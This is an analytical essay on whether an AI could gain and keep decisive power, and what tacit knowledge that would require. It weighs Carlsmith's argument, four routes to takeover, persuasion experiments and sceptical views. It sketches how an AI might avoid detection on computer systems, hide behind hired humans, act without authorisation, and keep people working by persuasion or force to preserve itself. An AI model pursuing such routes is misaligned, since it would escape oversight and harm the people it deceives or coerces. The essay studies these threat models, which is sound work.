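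## Which kind of tacit knowledge does an argument about AI power need?

An AI power argument holds that a system with superior intelligence could gain decisive control over world events. Much of the debate about such arguments concerns the system's goals. But the system would also need to know how to achieve them, and people have never put some of that knowledge into words.

### Where know-how comes in

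Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six premises. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers whether, by 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
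2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
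6. The loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

Carlsmith's argument involves know-how from the start, because the tasks he has in mind include scientific research, engineering, political strategy and persuasion. Know-how matters even more for the claim that humanity will permanently lose power, since the systems would have to succeed against people trying to stop them. He calls the step from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and notes that a system could outperform the best individuals without outperforming the best organisations.

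People often defend the argument by saying that we control what happens to chimpanzees because we are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice and have never controlled what happens to them, and a human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many places. Collins could use the same facts to argue that our power comes from knowledge we hold collectively, so a clever individual would not have that power. However, a language model doesn't start out like an uneducated human, because its training has already given it a large share of what societies have written down.

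### Four routes to power

Carlsmith describes about a dozen things that could help an AI gain power, including hacking, money, human labour and new weapons. Most belong to one of four routes: acting through computer systems, influencing people and institutions, inventing technology, and running an economy without human labour.

An AI that acts through computer systems needs technical knowledge, most of which people have written down. It also needs relational knowledge of the particular system, such as which machine the staff avoid restarting. Computers usually respond at once, so an AI can learn much of this by trying things. To avoid attention, it needs some sense of what the staff consider normal. Sending out huge files at three in the morning is routine for a television company but would look odd at a dentist's office. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents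 had acted on computer systems without authorisation.

Other routes go through people. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that an AI could get help by paying, tricking or blackmailing people, or just by asking. They point out that crime bosses have run their empires from prison, which shows that someone can exercise power without being physically present. But a crime boss has usually spent years among criminals before going to prison, so he knows whom to trust and has a reputation for punishing people who cross him. An AI would have to acquire that knowledge and reputation some other way.

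An AI that invents technology may need less collective knowledge than a scientist does. A scientist has to persuade colleagues that a result matters, but an AI can use a working weapon even if no one accepts the research behind it. It still has to choose which ideas to try, and somebody has to make the apparatus work. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Those assistants would probably have to be skilled already, since few novices completed the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. Carlsmith adds that some research needs laboratories, workers and time, which are hard to hide.

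Running an economy without human labour is the most demanding route to AI power. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up an organisation to study the safety of robots, write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands". This is slightly exaggerated, since computers already control power stations and pumps, but people still build and repair them. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed the opening of a factory in Arizona because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. If a company that had built many such factories could not rely on written instructions, an AI probably could not either. To run an economy without workers, it would need machines with the bodily skills and unsaid knowledge of nearly every trade.

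An economy in which machines dealt only with other machines would need little human collective knowledge. The machines would need conventions of their own, but they wouldn't have to know what people consider rude. Until the last human worker left, however, the AI would have to keep people willing to build the machines that would replace them.

| Route | Tacit knowledge needed | Must the AI have it? | What failure might look like |
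|---|---|---|---|
| Acting through computer systems | Relational knowledge of particular systems, and some collective knowledge of what looks normal | Mostly yes, but it can learn a good deal by trying | An administrator notices and cuts off its access |
| Influencing people and institutions | Collective knowledge, and relational knowledge of who really decides | It needs enough to predict reactions, and people it hires can supply much of the rest | People become suspicious and warn others |
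| Inventing technology | Relational and somatic knowledge at the bench, and some collective knowledge of the field | Technicians can supply the bodily skill and part of the unsaid knowledge | The device doesn't work and nobody can tell why |
| Running an economy without human labour | Somatic and relational knowledge of nearly every trade | Yes, it or its machines must have all of it | A part wears out and no machine can make another |

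### Persuading a council

Influencing an institution can involve all the difficulties Collins describes. Suppose an AI wants more computing power, and a company it controls applies to build a data centre outside a small town. The town council has to approve the plan.

The AI can read the minutes of every council meeting, which record how each member voted but not that the chair never goes against a retired engineer who sits in the public seats. This is relational knowledge, and many residents could tell the AI if it asked. Collective knowledge is harder to get by asking. An offer to pay for a new playground might seem generous in one town and like a bribe in another, and much may depend on whether the company makes the offer before or after people complain about the noise.

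The AI could hire a local lobbyist who knows all this. It would then need only enough social judgement to choose a good lobbyist and recognise bad advice. But the lobbyist will want to know who her client is, and she can resign or talk to a newspaper. An AI that uses other people's knowledge therefore depends on their continued cooperation, as any employer does.

The plan may fail quietly. A councillor might think the company's letters are a little too good and ask a reporter to find out who owns it, and the next council to receive an application would already have heard the story. By contrast, an AI that wrote to a million strangers asking for money could send clumsy letters, succeed with only one in a thousand, and still have a thousand donors. How much social judgement an AI needs therefore depends on how many attempts it gets and whether a failed attempt exposes it.

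### Evidence on persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

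Compared with the control chat, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points and professional canvassers by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3, and the models by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Many of them later practised against the model and studied the replies it would have generated in their place, but their score rose only to 9.7, an improvement that could be due to chance.

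Most of the models' advantage seems to have come from their speed. A model sent 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones.

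In Collins's terms, the debaters faced a somatic limit, since nobody can type a page of argument in a second. The result is not evidence that the models understood British voters better than the debaters did. But a model that can match champions even when slowed down must have a fair amount of social skill, at least for a short written argument.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years.

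The effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned many of the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

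We can learn little about lasting authority from these experiments. A prime minister or a company director has to keep the same people's cooperation for years, often while asking them to do things they dislike. The participants heard only one side and did not have to obey anybody. They also seemed largely unable to tell when a persuader's claims were false, so making false claims did the persuader almost no harm. Over several years, people would have more chances to check the claims and discuss them with each other, and a persuader with a reputation for lying might lose everyone's cooperation at once.

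Repeated conversations might have more lasting effects, and many people now talk to the same assistant every day. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the model had not been trying to win supporters. Affection for an assistant could give it considerable influence, but being fond of an assistant is very different from obeying it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power may go to whoever owns the models and decides what they argue for. In the experiments, people told the models what to argue, so the results are better evidence of what the models' owners could gain than of what the models could gain for themselves.

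### The sceptics

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform a great deal, but slowly. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Organisations have to change how they work, and laws may have to change too. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

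Some of what slows organisations down is probably tacit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that nobody has explained why radiologists still have their jobs by identifying an ability at which they beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, in which case a list of tasks AI does better would leave out things that matter in the job. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who imagine that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions.

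Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect AI to spread slowly where somebody has to approve each change. Their reasons apply less well to a system that acts without permission, because an AI could break into a bank that had never adopted it. Such a system would still face some outside limits, such as the time an experiment takes or a rival's defences. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself.

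Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that events could refute. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion experiments come close to testing the second prediction but don't settle it, because giving 21 pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor are also comparing AI with people who work in teams and use simple automated tools, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues did not even let their debaters paste in prepared text.

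In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith raise a more sweeping objection. They argue that a machine cannot equal human intelligence, for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex system, and they hold that nobody can model such a system in a way that would run on a computer. A society is complex in the same sense. Its members keep changing how they respond to one another, so records of their behavior are an unreliable guide to what they will do next. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take "a revolution in mathematics" greater than the invention of calculus. Landgrebe and Smith kept their core argument in the second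 edition in 2025, after language models had become fluent.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can write equations for a society, but people have always ruled societies without them. Politicians win elections by guessing roughly how voters will react and correcting their guesses as they go. An AI could do the same, and its human opponents would find the future just as hard to predict. The argument is therefore stronger against the idea that a machine could foresee everything than against the idea that it could predict people somewhat better than its rivals do.

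Collins and Thorne claim that language models are getting better than humans at librarianship. But they claim the models are "not going to exceed human understanding", because people will keep producing knowledge that nobody has written down yet. They call themselves "analysts not prophets" and say they can't rule out unforeseen developments. Even if they are right, a system could gain power without understanding more than humanity as a whole. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems of merely human ability could defeat us if there were enough of them. He asks us to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, who attack our civilisation using only the internet.

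Karnofsky's example shows that numbers could make up for a lack of superior understanding. But the attackers in it are people who grew up in families and know what a promise or a threat is. Collins thinks a language model lacks this kind of upbringing.

### Predicting a society and belonging to it

Collins asks whether a machine could make social judgements as a member of society does. An AI that seeks power may only need to predict those judgements. Carlsmith, for instance, requires the system to have a reasonably accurate model of what power over people would bring, but not to share anyone's sense of what is right. Similarly, a confidence trickster has to know that a polite clerk will not ask an old man for identification twice, but doesn't have to think that asking twice would be rude.

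Collins and Thorne give the study of Covid lockdowns as an example of a science that computers can hardly contribute to, and it also shows the difference. Experts had to estimate whether people would obey the restrictions, and to weigh lost schooling against lives saved. A computer might estimate obedience from surveys and movement records. No similar record exists of how much schooling a life is worth, because a society has to decide that. To exploit a lockdown, an AI would need only the estimate of obedience.

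Outsiders have conquered societies they barely understood. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and didn't speak the language of the Mexica, the people who dominated the region. He relied on Malintzin, an enslaved woman, to interpret, and on the Tlaxcalans, long-standing enemies of the Mexica, for thousands of fighters. The Mexica capital fell two years later, after a smallpox epidemic. Cortés used other people's collective knowledge, much as the AI in the data-centre example uses its lobbyist's. But he came from a society that had its own kings, alliances and betrayals. His success shows that a conqueror doesn't have to belong to the society he conquers, but it doesn't show that he could have succeeded without ever having belonged to a society.

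Prediction and membership are also harder to separate than the trickster suggests. The clerk's reaction is easy to predict because many clerks have reacted the same way. To predict how a general will respond to an order nobody has given before, an AI would need to weigh loyalty, law and shame much as other officers do. An outsider's predictions go out of date unless the outsider keeps getting feedback. A model may already estimate the average person's view of good manners better than most people can, but a plan that depends on one general needs a prediction about that particular general.

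Members also have other people's acceptance, which no amount of prediction provides. Many kinds of power, such as a judge's or a central bank's, last only as long as people treat the holder as entitled to it. But acceptance doesn't always depend on knowledge. Henry VI became king of England in 1422, when he was less than a year old, and a council governed in his name. People might give an AI authority for reasons that have little to do with its social judgement.

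Collins worries about something similar, which he calls "the Surrender", in his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*. His examples include customer service workers who give worse help because they follow their computer's instructions mindlessly. In a review of the book, Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, complains that Collins put the Surrender in the subtitle but hardly discussed it, and ignored psychological research on people's habit of deferring to computers. This seems a serious omission, because a machine that people obey too readily doesn't need to be socially fluent.

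In his review, Baum says that Collins pays too little attention to the ethical and social consequences of AI, and that long-term AI deserves attention now because it could be so important. He doesn't discuss whether an AI could take power or cause a catastrophe. He also questions Collins's emphasis on language. Language may set humans apart from other animals, but Baum thinks that difference is less relevant to AI. For an AI that breaks into computers or designs weapons, other abilities may indeed matter more.

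### Doing harm and staying in control

Causing great harm takes less knowledge than ruling. In 2017 a program called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting package to companies around the world and did roughly $10 billion of damage, by the American government's estimate. That is about a hundredth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's premise about damage. The people who released NotPetya knew something about Ukrainian businesses, but the program needed no social judgement to wipe a computer. A more capable system might do far more harm with little more collective knowledge, for example by attacking power grids.

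Carlsmith claims that humanity will permanently lose power. That would be harder to bring about, because people repair damage. After NotPetya hit it, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. An attacker would have to keep preventing this kind of recovery, or do so much damage that nobody could recover. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

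An AI that wanted to go on existing would also have to avoid destroying what it runs on. If it wrecked the human economy too early, nobody would replace its failed power supplies or make new chips. It would first need machines with the somatic and relational knowledge of the people who do this work. Until it had them, it would have to leave much of the economy to humans and keep them working, by payment, persuasion or force. It would then need enough collective knowledge to notice when they were about to stop.
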